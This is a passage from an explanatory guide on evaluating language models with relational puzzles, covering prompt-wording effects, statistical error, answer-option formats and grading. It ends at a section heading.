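| Invented names | asharge(x,y) | x asharge y |

A program produced the invented names by imitating the letter patterns of *Pride and Prejudice*, and Cohn and Blackwell kept only seven-letter results that were not close to any English word. The definitions are the same in all six forms, so the "disconnected" and "asharge" prompts differ in little except the names. (The prompts with invented names also leave out the name of the system.)

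All 32 models in the study answered the main set of 1,806 questions. Cohn and Blackwell could afford to run the extended set of 14,372 questions only on o1. Even one pass of o1 through the main set cost about $560. Their accuracy figures for different wordings therefore cover only o1, which is now two years old.

The choice between prefix and infix notation made little difference for o1. Its scores also generally didn't depend on whether the names were symbols, words or invented terms, though invented names gave the best scores on the hardest system, which had 22 relations. Pashby's models did worse with unfamiliar names when they gave only an answer, but showed little or no gap with 512 tokens of reasoning, and o1 always reasons before it answers. Both studies are consistent with the idea that unfamiliar names hurt a model's performance most when it can't work out what they mean before answering,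 but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to prove it.

Cohn and Blackwell compared o1's answers question by question and found that they often differed between the symbol, word and invented-name versions, even though the average scores were similar. The model might get a question right with "DC" but wrong with "asharge", or the reverse.

They tried more drastic changes on RCC-8, a system of eight relations between regions. Each version of the test had 80 questions, and o1 answered every question three times.

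| How the prompt described the eight relations | o1's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No definitions, only the name of the system | 81% |
| Definitions attached to the wrong standard symbols | 80% |
| Definitions with words in infix notation | 71% |
| Logical formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting code | 65% |
| Drawings made of letters, with invented names | 53% |

Without definitions, o1 must have relied on what it had learned about RCC-8 in training. With the symbols swapped, that knowledge would have led it to wrong answers, but it still scored 80 percent, so it could follow definitions that contradicted its training. The low score for LaTeX appears to come from the code rather than the logic, because the same formulas in ordinary logical symbols had little effect on accuracy.

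The drawings show regions as rows of letters, for example XXXX~YYYY for two separate regions. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that o1 reasons less well from diagrams, especially when invented names prevent it from recognizing the system. The drawings also contain less information than the definitions. For separate regions the prompt shows both possible orders, but for touching regions it shows only x on the left, and a reader has to infer that the order doesn't matter. Some of the drop may therefore come from this missing information rather than from the change in format.

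Label failures also occurred on the RCC-8 questions, where 10 of the 33 model configurations sometimes broke the answer format or used a relation name that doesn't exist. For instance, o4-mini once wrote "TPPPi" instead of "TPPi".

### How large a difference chance can produce

Before explaining a gap between two wordings, a tester needs to know whether chance could have produced it. The basic tool is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar puzzles would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a success rate p on n puzzles:

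SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 60 puzzles and a score of 50 percent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/60) = 0.065, or about 6.5 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 37 to 63 percent. Halving the standard error to about 3.2 points takes four times as many puzzles, or 240.

The formula fails for small tests with scores near 0 or 100 percent. A model that solves 60 out of 60 puzzles gets a standard error of zero, which implies that its true rate is certain to be 100 percent. But a model with a true rate of 95 percent would solve all 60 almost one time in twenty. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, a 2026 study of coding tests, cites work by Bowyer and colleagues showing this failure on small benchmarks. Since good models now score close to 100 percent on short kinship puzzles, an exact method is safer for those puzzles.

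When the same puzzles appear in both wordings, the comparison should use the pairs. Qwen3.8-Max's 500 pairs divide like this:

| | Right in invented words | Wrong in invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Right in ordinary words | 460 | 32 |
| Wrong in ordinary words | 5 | 3 |

The 463 pairs with the same result in both versions say nothing about which version is easier. McNemar's test uses only the 37 discordant pairs, those that the model solved in one version and not the other. If the wording made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 32 to 5 is

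2 × [C(37,0) + C(37,1) + … + C(37,5)]/2³⁷ ≈ 0.000007

where C(37,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 37. Seven in a million is far too small to blame on luck, even though the gap is only 5.4 points.

For Qwen3.8-Max, the evidence for a wording effect comes mainly from the 66 of 500 puzzles whose answer is "great-aunt" or "great-uncle". They account for 21 puzzles of the 27-puzzle gap between its two totals. On the other 434, it solved 428 in ordinary words and 422 in invented ones. It solved 10 of these only in ordinary words and 4 only in invented ones, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 18 percent of the time. The other three models still have gaps of 41.7, 22.8 and 9.0 points on those 434 puzzles.

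A split of 10 to 4 doesn't show that the wording has no effect either. With 14 discordant pairs, only a split of 12 to 2 or more uneven would pass the usual 5 percent threshold, so the test could easily miss a modest effect.

Pairing adds more precision when the two sets of results are more similar. In Miller's example, where the puzzle scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. For Qwen3.8-Max, it lowers the standard error of the gap only slightly, from 1.3 points to 1.2, because the model failed just three puzzles in both versions.

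### What a single prompt hides

The best-known figure on prompt wording comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, in which Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts and found differences of up to 76 accuracy points with LLaMA-2-13B. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so comparing models in a single format could favor one by accident. The models tested are now several generations old, so the result shouldn't serve as an estimate for current ones.

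A more recent check comes from Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. In May 2026 they reported results for ten small models, with between one and eight billion parameters, on five benchmarks. None of the benchmarks consists of relational puzzles, but the design carries over easily. Every model answered the same 500 questions from each benchmark in five prompt variants. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the variants were:

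- a plain request for the letter of the right option
- the instruction before the question instead of around it
- three solved examples before the question
- no instruction, just the question followed by "The answer is:"
- a request to think step by step and put the letter on the last line

Karmakar and Chatterjee subtracted each model's lowest score from its highest, leaving out the step-by-step variant. The table gives this spread for half the models on ARC-Challenge and on SST-2, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

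| Model | Parameters | Spread on SST-2 | Spread on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.1 billion | 2.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 8.4 points | 4.6 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0 billion | 45.6 points | 37.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 7.0 billion | 91.6 points | 56.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 50.0 points | 10.4 points |

A tester who tried only one prompt on Gemma-3-4B would not know that another reasonable prompt would change its score by 37 points. Model size did not reliably predict how much scores varied across prompts. The correlation between parameter count and this spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the five benchmarks, and with only ten models, none of these values was distinguishable from zero.

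Some of the largest spreads probably have little to do with understanding. A spread of 91.6 points means that DeepSeek-R1-7B scored at most 8.4 percent with one of the prompts. The task has two possible answers, so a model that misread the reviews would still be right about half the time. A score that low suggests that the scoring program could not find the answers in the replies.

Karmakar and Chatterjee confirmed a failure of this kind with the step-by-step variant. Their program normally read the answer from the start of the reply, where a model that reasons first writes a word such as "Let" or "The". Five models that averaged 79.6 percent with the other prompts appeared to fall to 14.2 percent, well under the guess rate of 25 percent. When a better program looked for the answer anywhere in the same replies, the average rose to 75.5 percent. When the models instead had to add a final letter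 after their reasoning, the average was 80.8 percent. Without the saved replies, the drop would have looked like evidence that reasoning hurts small models.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. They gave seven models twelve versions of each prompt. Under a common scoring method, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, Gemma 2 scored from 25 to 90 percent on ARC-Challenge, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model instead judged whether each written reply matched the right answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

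Wording still affected individual questions, even though the averages were stable. Human readers checked replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73 percent of the questions, all twelve versions led to the same verdict, right or wrong; for the rest, the verdict depended on the wording. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the verdict was constant for only 52 percent. o1 behaved similarly on QSTRBench, where its accuracy hardly changed but it got different questions wrong.

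### More puzzles, more wordings or more runs

A tester can use extra replies to try new puzzles, try new wordings of the same puzzles, or repeat identical prompts. Each reduces a different kind of uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time. Repeating identical prompts reduces only the second kind.

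Miller's formulas put numbers on this for a test where puzzles range evenly from impossible to certain and the average score is 50 percent:

| Puzzles | Runs of each | Total replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 6.5 points |
| 60 | 4 | 240 | 4.6 points |
| 60 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.7 points |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 3.2 points |

Testing 240 different puzzles once each gives a more precise score than testing 60 puzzles four times each, and more repeats cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 60 puzzles. People often mistakenly treat four runs of 60 puzzles as 240 independent results, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points instead of the correct 4.6.

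Repeating each question helps more when comparing two models or two wordings, because pairing already removes much of the noise from the questions. Wang gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions, on which models score near 50 percent. An unpaired comparison can detect a difference as small as about 11 points, and a paired one about 8. If the tester also averages many answers to each question, the paired comparison can detect a difference of between 2 and 4 points.

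Repeats are also the right choice when the puzzles already include every case of interest. The 80 RCC-8 questions in QSTRBench cover all eight converses, all eight sets of neighbours and all 64 compositions. Someone who cares only about RCC-8 has no further questions to sample, and the remaining uncertainty is whether o1 would give the same answers again.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is a poor substitute for repeats. Miller warns that it can change the average score and turn noise in the answers into larger differences between questions. Answers can also still vary, as Cohn and Blackwell saw at a temperature of zero with a fixed seed. For answer-only tests, Miller recommends reading the probability of the right answer directly, as Qin and colleagues did in their tests with two facts. This removes sampling noise, but it resembles the scoring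 method that made Gemma 2 look so unstable to Hua and colleagues, so a tester should compare the probabilities with a sample of written replies.

More puzzles and more runs both leave the effect of the wording untouched. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, models this with a separate term for each source of variation. For one model at one temperature, with N puzzles, V wordings and R runs, the main terms are:

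Variance of the score ≈ σ²(puzzle)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(puzzle × wording)/(NV) + σ²(run)/(NVR)

Each σ² measures how much the results vary for that reason. The third term covers cases like o1's, in which changing names helps on some questions and hurts on others. Only a larger V reduces the second term. If equally sensible wordings give scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, a test with 6,000 puzzles in one wording has a standard error of about 3.1 points, nearly all of it due to the wording. Collecting the same 6,000 replies from 1,200 puzzles in five wordings reduces the standard error to about 2 points.

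How much wording matters depends on the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four wordings. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, and the terms involving wording accounted for 2.7 percent. The best plan was to use every available question before adding wordings. For the same budget, asking every question three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error. Messing recommends a small pilot to find which variance term is largest.

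The formula applies to interchangeable wordings, which must set the same task, use the same answer format and allow the same room to reason. Pashby's invented words don't qualify because they also require the model to apply definitions. The two scores, 98.4 and 93.0 percent, belong in separate columns because their average would describe neither version.

Repeated runs are also needed to tell whether a wording has had any effect. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt sensitivity, uses one run for each question and wording. If an answer changes, the cause could be the new wording or random variation between runs, so its figure for the effect of wording is an upper bound.

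Different wordings of one puzzle are not independent evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions. A program draws questions at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original test. It keeps all the wordings of each question together and recalculates the score. The variation in the score over thousands of these resamples gives the interval. Pashby's intervals come from 10,000 resamples of whole families, which keep both versions of each family's puzzle together.

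A tester who can collect 2,400 replies for a new kinship test could write 400 puzzles in three interchangeable wordings and run each prompt once, which takes 1,200 replies. The other 1,200 would allow four more runs of 100 of those puzzles in every wording. If answers change as often between runs of the same prompt as between wordings, the wording is not causing the changes.

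## Whether to offer answer options, and when to let the model reason

Pashby's models did much better on invented words once the prompt listed the permitted terms or gave each one a letter. A list helps legitimately when it shows which words count as answers. It can also let a model find the answer without working out the relation, and in some tests it leads a model to pick a wrong option even though it can produce the right answer. The effect depends on which options the tester lists and on whether the model reasons before or after seeing them.

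### One puzzle in five formats

Rosa is Emil's sister, and Emil is Jan's father, so Rosa is Jan's aunt. A tester can ask for that answer in at least five ways:

| Format | What follows the two facts | What a model can do without solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | What is Rosa to Jan? | Repeat a word from the facts, such as "sister" |
| Printed list | What is Rosa to Jan? Choose from: mother, father, daughter, son, sister, brother, grandmother, grandfather, aunt, uncle, niece, nephew, cousin, mother-in-law, father-in-law | Drop the seven terms for men and guess among the other eight |
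| Lettered options | What is Rosa to Jan? A. mother B. uncle C. aunt D. grandfather | Drop B and D and toss a coin |
| Yes, no or unknown | Is Rosa Jan's aunt? Answer yes, no or unknown. | Agree with a plausible suggestion |
| None of the others | What is Rosa to Jan? A. mother B. sister C. grandmother D. none of the other answers | Arrive at a wrong relation, fail to find it in the list and choose D |

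A random guess on the lettered version is right one time in four, but a model that uses only the fact that Rosa is a woman can guess right one time in two. Better wrong options would be "mother", "sister" and "niece", because all three are terms for women and two of them match likely mistakes. "Sister" repeats a fact from the puzzle, and "niece", if Jan is a girl, gives Jan's relation to Rosa instead of Rosa's relation to Jan.

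When the answer options are yes, no and unknown, the model only has to check a relation that the tester has proposed, so the tester needs to propose false relations as well as true ones. The "unknown" option at least gives the model an alternative to guessing.

### Reasoning before or after the options appear

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much options add. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks that ranged from school arithmetic to graduate science. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o as well as open models with roughly 3 to 72 billion parameters. The main conditions were:

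- the question alone, with reasoning and a free answer
- the question and the options together, followed by reasoning
- the question alone with reasoning, then the options, then a single letter
- the options alone, without the question
- the question with one option replaced by "No other option is correct", which was the right answer in one out of every k questions with k options

Comparing the raw scores from the first two conditions would be unfair, because a model with options can guess. Suppose a model solves a share A_FT of the questions as free text. Given k options, it should still solve those, and a blind guess on each of the others will be right one time in k. Its expected score is

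A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k = 1/k + A_FT(k − 1)/k

Raman and colleagues subtract this from A_MC, the score the model actually gets with options. They call the result exploitation:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

If a model scores 80 percent with four options and 60 percent without them, guessing should raise its score from 60 to 70 percent, which is half of the 20-point gap. The other 10 points are E, calculated as (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.10, and come from some other help that the options give.

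Since A_MC cannot exceed 1, E is at most (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k. For a model that already solves 98 percent of short kinship puzzles without options, offering four options can add at most 1.5 percentage points beyond the gain from guessing. Inflation is a bigger worry on long stories, where free-text answers are often wrong.

Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when the options came before the reasoning, and the difference was larger for reasoning models. o3 must be an exception, because it scored 77.3 percent without options and could gain at most 22.7 points. Nearly every model exceeded its expected score, so guessing doesn't explain the gap.

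Models sometimes work out a wrong answer and then pick the closest option. This happened in about 23 percent of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found the same behavior in frontier models, which sometimes stated that their computed value was not listed and then chose the closest option. In a kinship puzzle, a model that wrongly arrived at "great-aunt" could likewise choose "aunt".

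When the models reasoned before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores still predicted free-text performance well. This is harder to arrange with reasoning models, which start reasoning again once the options appear. Raman and colleagues could prevent that only with the Qwen3 models, by switching off their reasoning for the second step.

The inflation is probably smaller on relational puzzles, which none of the 15 benchmarks contains. Many of the benchmark questions ask for a number, so four options reduce an unlimited range to a few candidates that a model can test one by one. A kinship puzzle has perhaps fifteen possible answers, most of which the model has already learned. Strict grading may also have widened the measured gap, because free answers, unlike letters, had to match the key under a program's rules.

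### Answering from the options alone

The options can give the answer away even without the question. In the options-only condition, the best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above the guess rate. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tried this with 12 models and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7 percent of the ARC science questions, most of which have four options, from the options alone.

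More reasoning raised options-only accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions, one model wrote about 619 tokens instead of 4 before answering from the options alone. Its accuracy rose from 34.3 to 38.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

To find out how models can answer correctly from the options alone, Balepur and colleagues read 180 written explanations. The models often tried to reconstruct the missing question. On ARC, the reconstructed question matched the real one 83 percent of the time when the model answered correctly and 9 percent when it answered wrongly. Reconstructing a question takes knowledge, so a high options-only score doesn't prove that a benchmark is broken.

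Other explanations relied on cruder cues. One question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only these options, without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct answer, the engine, on the grounds that it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. A kinship puzzle has the same flaw if its options are "aunt", "uncle", "nephew" and "grandfather", since "aunt" is the only female term.

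A related check removes the passage but keeps the question and the options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) did this with RACE, a reading test with four options per question. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.3 percent with the passage and still got 67.4 percent without it.

The equivalent check for a relational puzzle is to delete the facts and ask only what Rosa is to Jan. If the score stays above the guess rate, the names, the options or an uneven mix of right answers must be revealing something about the answer. Rosa's name alone rules out "uncle", for example. The check takes one extra run and will catch leaks that a solver cannot detect.

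### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the right answer in each question with "None of the other answers", so a model couldn't succeed by recognizing the right answer and had to reject all the other options. Accuracy fell by an average of 57 percent relative to the original on MMLU and 50 percent on a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions. On the English MMLU questions, o3-mini dropped from 89 to 65 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 to 40 and GPT-3.5 from 66 to 9.

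Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly been recalling answers instead of reasoning. But GPT-3.5 scored 9 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from random choice, so it must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers also note that exam questions often include such an option and that it is rarely correct. The drop therefore combines failures of reasoning with a learned tendency to avoid that option, and the averages cannot separate the two.

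Some models have the opposite bias. When Raman and colleagues hid the questions and included "No other option is correct" among the answers, reasoning models chose it 55.8 percent of the time, although it was right only 25 percent of the time. Their written reasoning often treated the task as a trick question.

A fairer version first finds the questions that a model solves reliably and removes the right option only from those. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (October 2026) did this, and told the models that there might be no valid option and that choosing an invalid one would lose them one point. Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose an invalid option on 9.1 percent of the questions it had reliably solved, GPT-5-mini on 12.8 percent and GPT-4.1-nano on 45.5 percent. Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because these models could find the right answer when it was listed.

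When the correct answer is missing from the list, the remaining options strongly affect whether a model selects "none of the above". *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models built for choosing from lists, including a version of GPT-6 Luna. The models correctly selected "none of the above" 93 to 100 percent of the time when the wrong options came from unrelated questions, but 7 to 37 percent of the time on European Court of Human Rights cases that kept their own wrong options. If a tester removes "aunt" from the list for Rosa and Jan, "father, son, uncle" will be much easier to reject than "mother, sister, niece".

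A model can also correctly choose "none" after faulty reasoning. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, used 300 bAbI puzzles about where something is or was. Each answer depends on three facts, and the researchers added two irrelevant ones. When "Something else" was always the right option, GPT-4o chose it in 83.7 percent of the puzzles, but people who read its working judged every step correct in only 41.8 percent of the puzzles. So at least half of its correct choices followed faulty reasoning. That reasoning presumably still led to the right option because many wrong conclusions were also missing from the list.

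### When options or letters lower a score

The same bAbI puzzles are the closest available test of how answer options affect results on small relational puzzles. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The table compares free answers with answers chosen from five options. The right place was always listed, and "Something else" was always wrong. The last column applies E to these scores.

| Model | Free answer | Five options | E in points |
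|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 80.0% | −5.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.7% | 38.3% | −23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.7% | 69.7% | 6.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 36.3% | 49.7% | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.7% | 14.3% | −35.8 |

The answer options hurt performance for three of the five models. GPT-4o's raw loss of 2.3 points could easily be chance with 300 puzzles, but the model also gained nothing from being able to guess. Llama 3.2 1B scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Its working was entirely correct in 36.3 percent of the puzzles, so it must often have reached the right answer and then failed to select it.

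Yes-or-no questions distorted the results in a different way. Song and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was true or false. GPT-4o was right 97.0 percent of the time when the proposal was false and 67.7 percent when it was true. Gemma 7B scored 19.0 percent on false proposals and 99.3 percent on true ones, so it agreed with most proposals. Gemma would score far above GPT-4o on a test containing only true proposals.

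Wrong options can also mislead a model that answers correctly without them. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested five fairly small models on questions without options, then took the 1,529 cases they had answered correctly and added wrong options that were better known than the right one. The models then answered only 52.0 percent of those cases correctly. In 99.8 percent of the errors, the model picked a more popular option than the correct one. Kinship terms also differ in familiarity, so a model might pick "grandmother" when the answer is "great-aunt", though nobody seems to have measured this.

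Asking a model to reply with only a letter can raise or lower its score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, August 2026) describes models that were trained further to reason in Greek. All 12 of the trained versions compared scored lower than the original model on commonsense questions, by about 3 points. When the researchers asked 300 of the same questions again and allowed only a letter in reply, the trained models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. The deficit appeared only when the models reasoned at length, which suggests that forgetting during training did not cause it.

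On logic questions with three possible answers, the original model scored 29.6 percent in the letter-only format, below the 33 percent expected from guessing. A tester who saw only that result might conclude that the model could not do logic at all. Kirouane and Petrocheilos decided that asking for only a letter was a valid way to test common sense but not logic, which needs room for working.

Pashby's kinship puzzles are also a kind of logic, yet Gemma 4 31B solved 99 percent of them with a letter code and its reasoning channel off. The difference may come from the number of steps as well as the models. If a model can combine two facts without writing anything down, requiring a letter-only reply lowers its score very little. With longer chains, the tester should expect the score to fall because the model can't write out its working, rather than because it has to answer with a letter.

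### Option order, prompt wording and thinking

A lettered list also has an order, and some models answer differently when it changes. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options so that the right answer appeared once in each position. Their flip rate is the share of questions on which a model did not choose the same content every time. They compared the usual format with a two-step version, in which the model gave a free answer and then matched it to the options. These are the results for 1,140 MMLU questions:

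| Model | Options at once: accuracy | Options at once: flip rate | Free answer first: accuracy | Free answer first: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 81.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 83.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 68.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 59.4% | 49.4% |

GPT-4.1 mini became more consistent but not more accurate. Part of the gain in consistency comes from the method itself, because Hanna and Feng repeated only the matching step for each new order. Some of the flips in every column may also be ordinary variation between runs.

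Accuracy can also improve without answers becoming more stable. When Llama was asked to reason first, its accuracy rose to 65.6 percent and the spread of its accuracy across the four positions shrank from 5.6 points to 0.8, but its flip rate hardly changed, at 53.3 percent. The model no longer favored particular positions, but it still changed its answer on about half of the questions, which a tester who looked only at average accuracy by position would have missed.

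Strong reasoning models are much less sensitive. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models questions from the American law-school admission test, which has five options per question. Kimi K2 Thinking correctly answered all 77 questions on the official April 2025 test, which is newer than anything in the models' training data. The table shows how two of the models did on another 1,037 questions from ten older tests.

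| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Expert role and a prescribed method | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Letter-only reply, thinking on | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Options in a different order | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Thinking off | 95.5% | 95.4% |

Neither the wording nor the order of the options made a measurable difference. Requiring a letter-only reply did not lower accuracy as long as the model could think first. Turning the thinking off nearly quadrupled GPT-5's error rate and roughly doubled Claude Opus 4's. On the official test, their accuracy fell by 5.2 and 7.8 points, or four and six extra mistakes. Nearly all of Claude Opus 4's loss on the older tests came from logical reasoning, where its accuracy fell from 97.9 to 94.0 percent, while on reading comprehension it lost only 0.2 points.

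A small model in the same study, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, behaved quite differently. Changing the order of the options changed whether its answer was right on 308 of the 1,037 questions. Its average score barely moved because 150 answers changed in one direction and 158 in the other.

These results support using a letter-only reply with a strong reasoning model, provided its reasoning stays on. They are weaker evidence about true answer-only tests, because the thinking-off runs appear to have used the plain question, which left the models free to write out some working in their replies. Forbidding this working might have reduced performance more. Every condition included the answer options, so Ku could not measure how much they helped.

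### Which format to use for which purpose

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote exam questions as multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in and open questions. GLM4-9B, a small open model, solved 76.7 percent of the questions in at least one format but only 12.1 percent in all four. The first figure includes a lot of luck, because a format counted as solved if the model got at least two of three paraphrases right, and random guessing would achieve that half the time on true-or-false questions. Even so, a score in one format is a poor substitute for a score in another, at least for a small model. The choice of format should depend on what the tester wants to know.

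| What the tester wants to know | Format | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model will be right in everyday use | Free answer | Whatever users will normally have |
| Whether the model can work out the relation at all | Free answer first, then a full list of terms to match it to | On, before the list appears |
| What the model can do without visible working | One term or letter from a full list | Off, with a check of the replies |
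| Which of several models is better | The same full list for all, in a new random order for each puzzle | The same setting for all |
| Whether the model rejects wrong answers | Puzzles it already solves, some with the right option removed | On |

A full list contains every relation that could be an answer anywhere in the test. It shows the model which labels are valid without narrowing the choice to three or four candidates. A long list does not necessarily reduce accuracy much. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) increased the number of options from 4 to 100, and with easy wrong options, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 99.98 to 98.98 percent.

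Options are least harmful when the aim is to compare models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 150 news questions with and without options. The options raised accuracy but did not change how the models ranked. A ranking can still change if some models are much better than others at using or rejecting the options, as happened when Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell behind GPT-4o on "None of the other answers". Running a sample of the puzzles with free answers would reveal such a change.

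For the last purpose in the table, the right option should be missing from only some of the puzzles, and puzzles with and without it should be scored separately. Otherwise a model could succeed by always choosing "none of the others". The tester should also read any working the model shows, since a model can infer the wrong relation and still choose the right option.

### Grading free answers

Free answers avoid most of these problems but need more careful grading. For Rosa and Jan, a grader should accept "aunt", "auntie", "paternal aunt" and "his father's sister", and reject "relative", which is true but too vague. The tester should decide before the run whether an incomplete term such as "grandchild" earns a point.

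The direction of the relation needs its own check. If the question asks what Rosa is to Jan and the correct answer is "aunt", the reply "Jan is Rosa's nephew" still implies the right relation, provided Jan is a boy. "Nephew" alone is wrong, but it suggests that the model combined the facts correctly and then reversed the result. A program that only searches for "aunt" would reject "Jan is Rosa's nephew" and accept "Jan is Rosa's aunt", which is false.

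The easiest way to fix the order of the names is to have the model complete the sentence "Rosa is Jan's …". If the model can reply in its own words, the grader should extract the relation and both names in order, and take the converse of the relation when the names are reversed. The same rule works for directions. If the question asks where the well lies from the gate and the answer is north-east, "The gate is south-west of the well" is also correct.

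The grader also has to find the final answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos first used a program that treated the last option mentioned in the reply as the answer. If a model gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program graded one of those instead. In one test, this error alone gave the models trained in Greek an apparent lead of 29.8 points, because the original model wrote longer explanations. The remedy was to read the requested answer line first and to report how often it was missing.

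A program that matches words is too crude to score varied replies. Hanna and Feng hid the options from GPT-4.1 mini, then matched its free answers to them by wording and similarity of meaning, and it scored 46.7 percent. When the model did the matching itself, it scored 81.6 percent. The first method clearly missed many correct answers, but the second score may be too high, because a model that sees the options can pick a better one than its free answer justified. A matching model should therefore receive only the final answer and the accepted terms, without the facts of the puzzle, so that it can't solve the puzzle itself.

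Liu and colleagues graded each open answer by majority vote among three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a check of 200 replies, this automatic scoring agreed with human graders 95.3 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to score a model that gets half of its answers right. But if a model solves 98 percent of short kinship puzzles, a grader that is wrong on nearly 5 percent of replies would make more mistakes than the model.

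Kinship terms are easier to grade than open exam answers, so grading errors should be less common, and the tester can avoid most of them with little effort. A program can accept every reply whose answer line contains only the correct term, and a person can read the rest. For a strong model on 500 puzzles, that may be only a few dozen replies.

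## Zero-shot or few-shot: what examples in the prompt add

Besides describing the answer they want, testers can show it by putting a few solved puzzles before the new one. If the score rises, the model may have learned only where to write the answer rather than how to solve the puzzle.

### What a solved example can supply

Take the puzzle in which Rosa is Emil's sister and Emil is Jan's father. Suppose the tester asks "How are Rosa and Jan related?" and the scoring program expects "[aunt]". Each of these examples would help in a different way:

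| What it supplies | Solved example | What the model can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | What color is snow? [white] | The answer is one word in square brackets |
| Conventions | Otto is Pia's son. How are Otto and Pia related? [son] | The answer says what the first person is to the second, so "aunt" is right and "nephew" is wrong |
| A method | Vera is Hugo's mother. Hugo is Sami's father. How are Vera and Sami related? Vera is the parent of Sami's parent, and she is a woman. [grandmother] | Find the person who appears in both facts, combine the relations, then choose the word that fits the person's sex |
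| A hint at the answer | Dora is Karl's sister. Karl is Mia's father. How are Dora and Mia related? [aunt] | The facts have the same pattern, so the model can copy the answer |

Most examples supply several of these at once. The one about Dora also shows the brackets and the direction of the relation. Format also includes the length of the answer, so an example that gives only "[aunt]" suggests that the model shouldn't write out any reasoning, which can matter more than the brackets.

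Few-shot prompting became popular in 2020, when Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could do a new task from a handful of examples, with no change to its parameters. In 2022, Wei and colleagues added written reasoning to the examples, and Kojima and colleagues found that the words "Let's think step by step" could produce such reasoning without any examples. The same year, Min and colleagues replaced the examples' labels with random ones, and accuracy on classification tasks barely fell. The models must have been using something other than correct answers in the examples, such as the format or the range of possible labels. Working out a kinship relation takes more steps than classifying a sentence, so the finding may not carry over to relational puzzles.

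### When examples mostly repair the format

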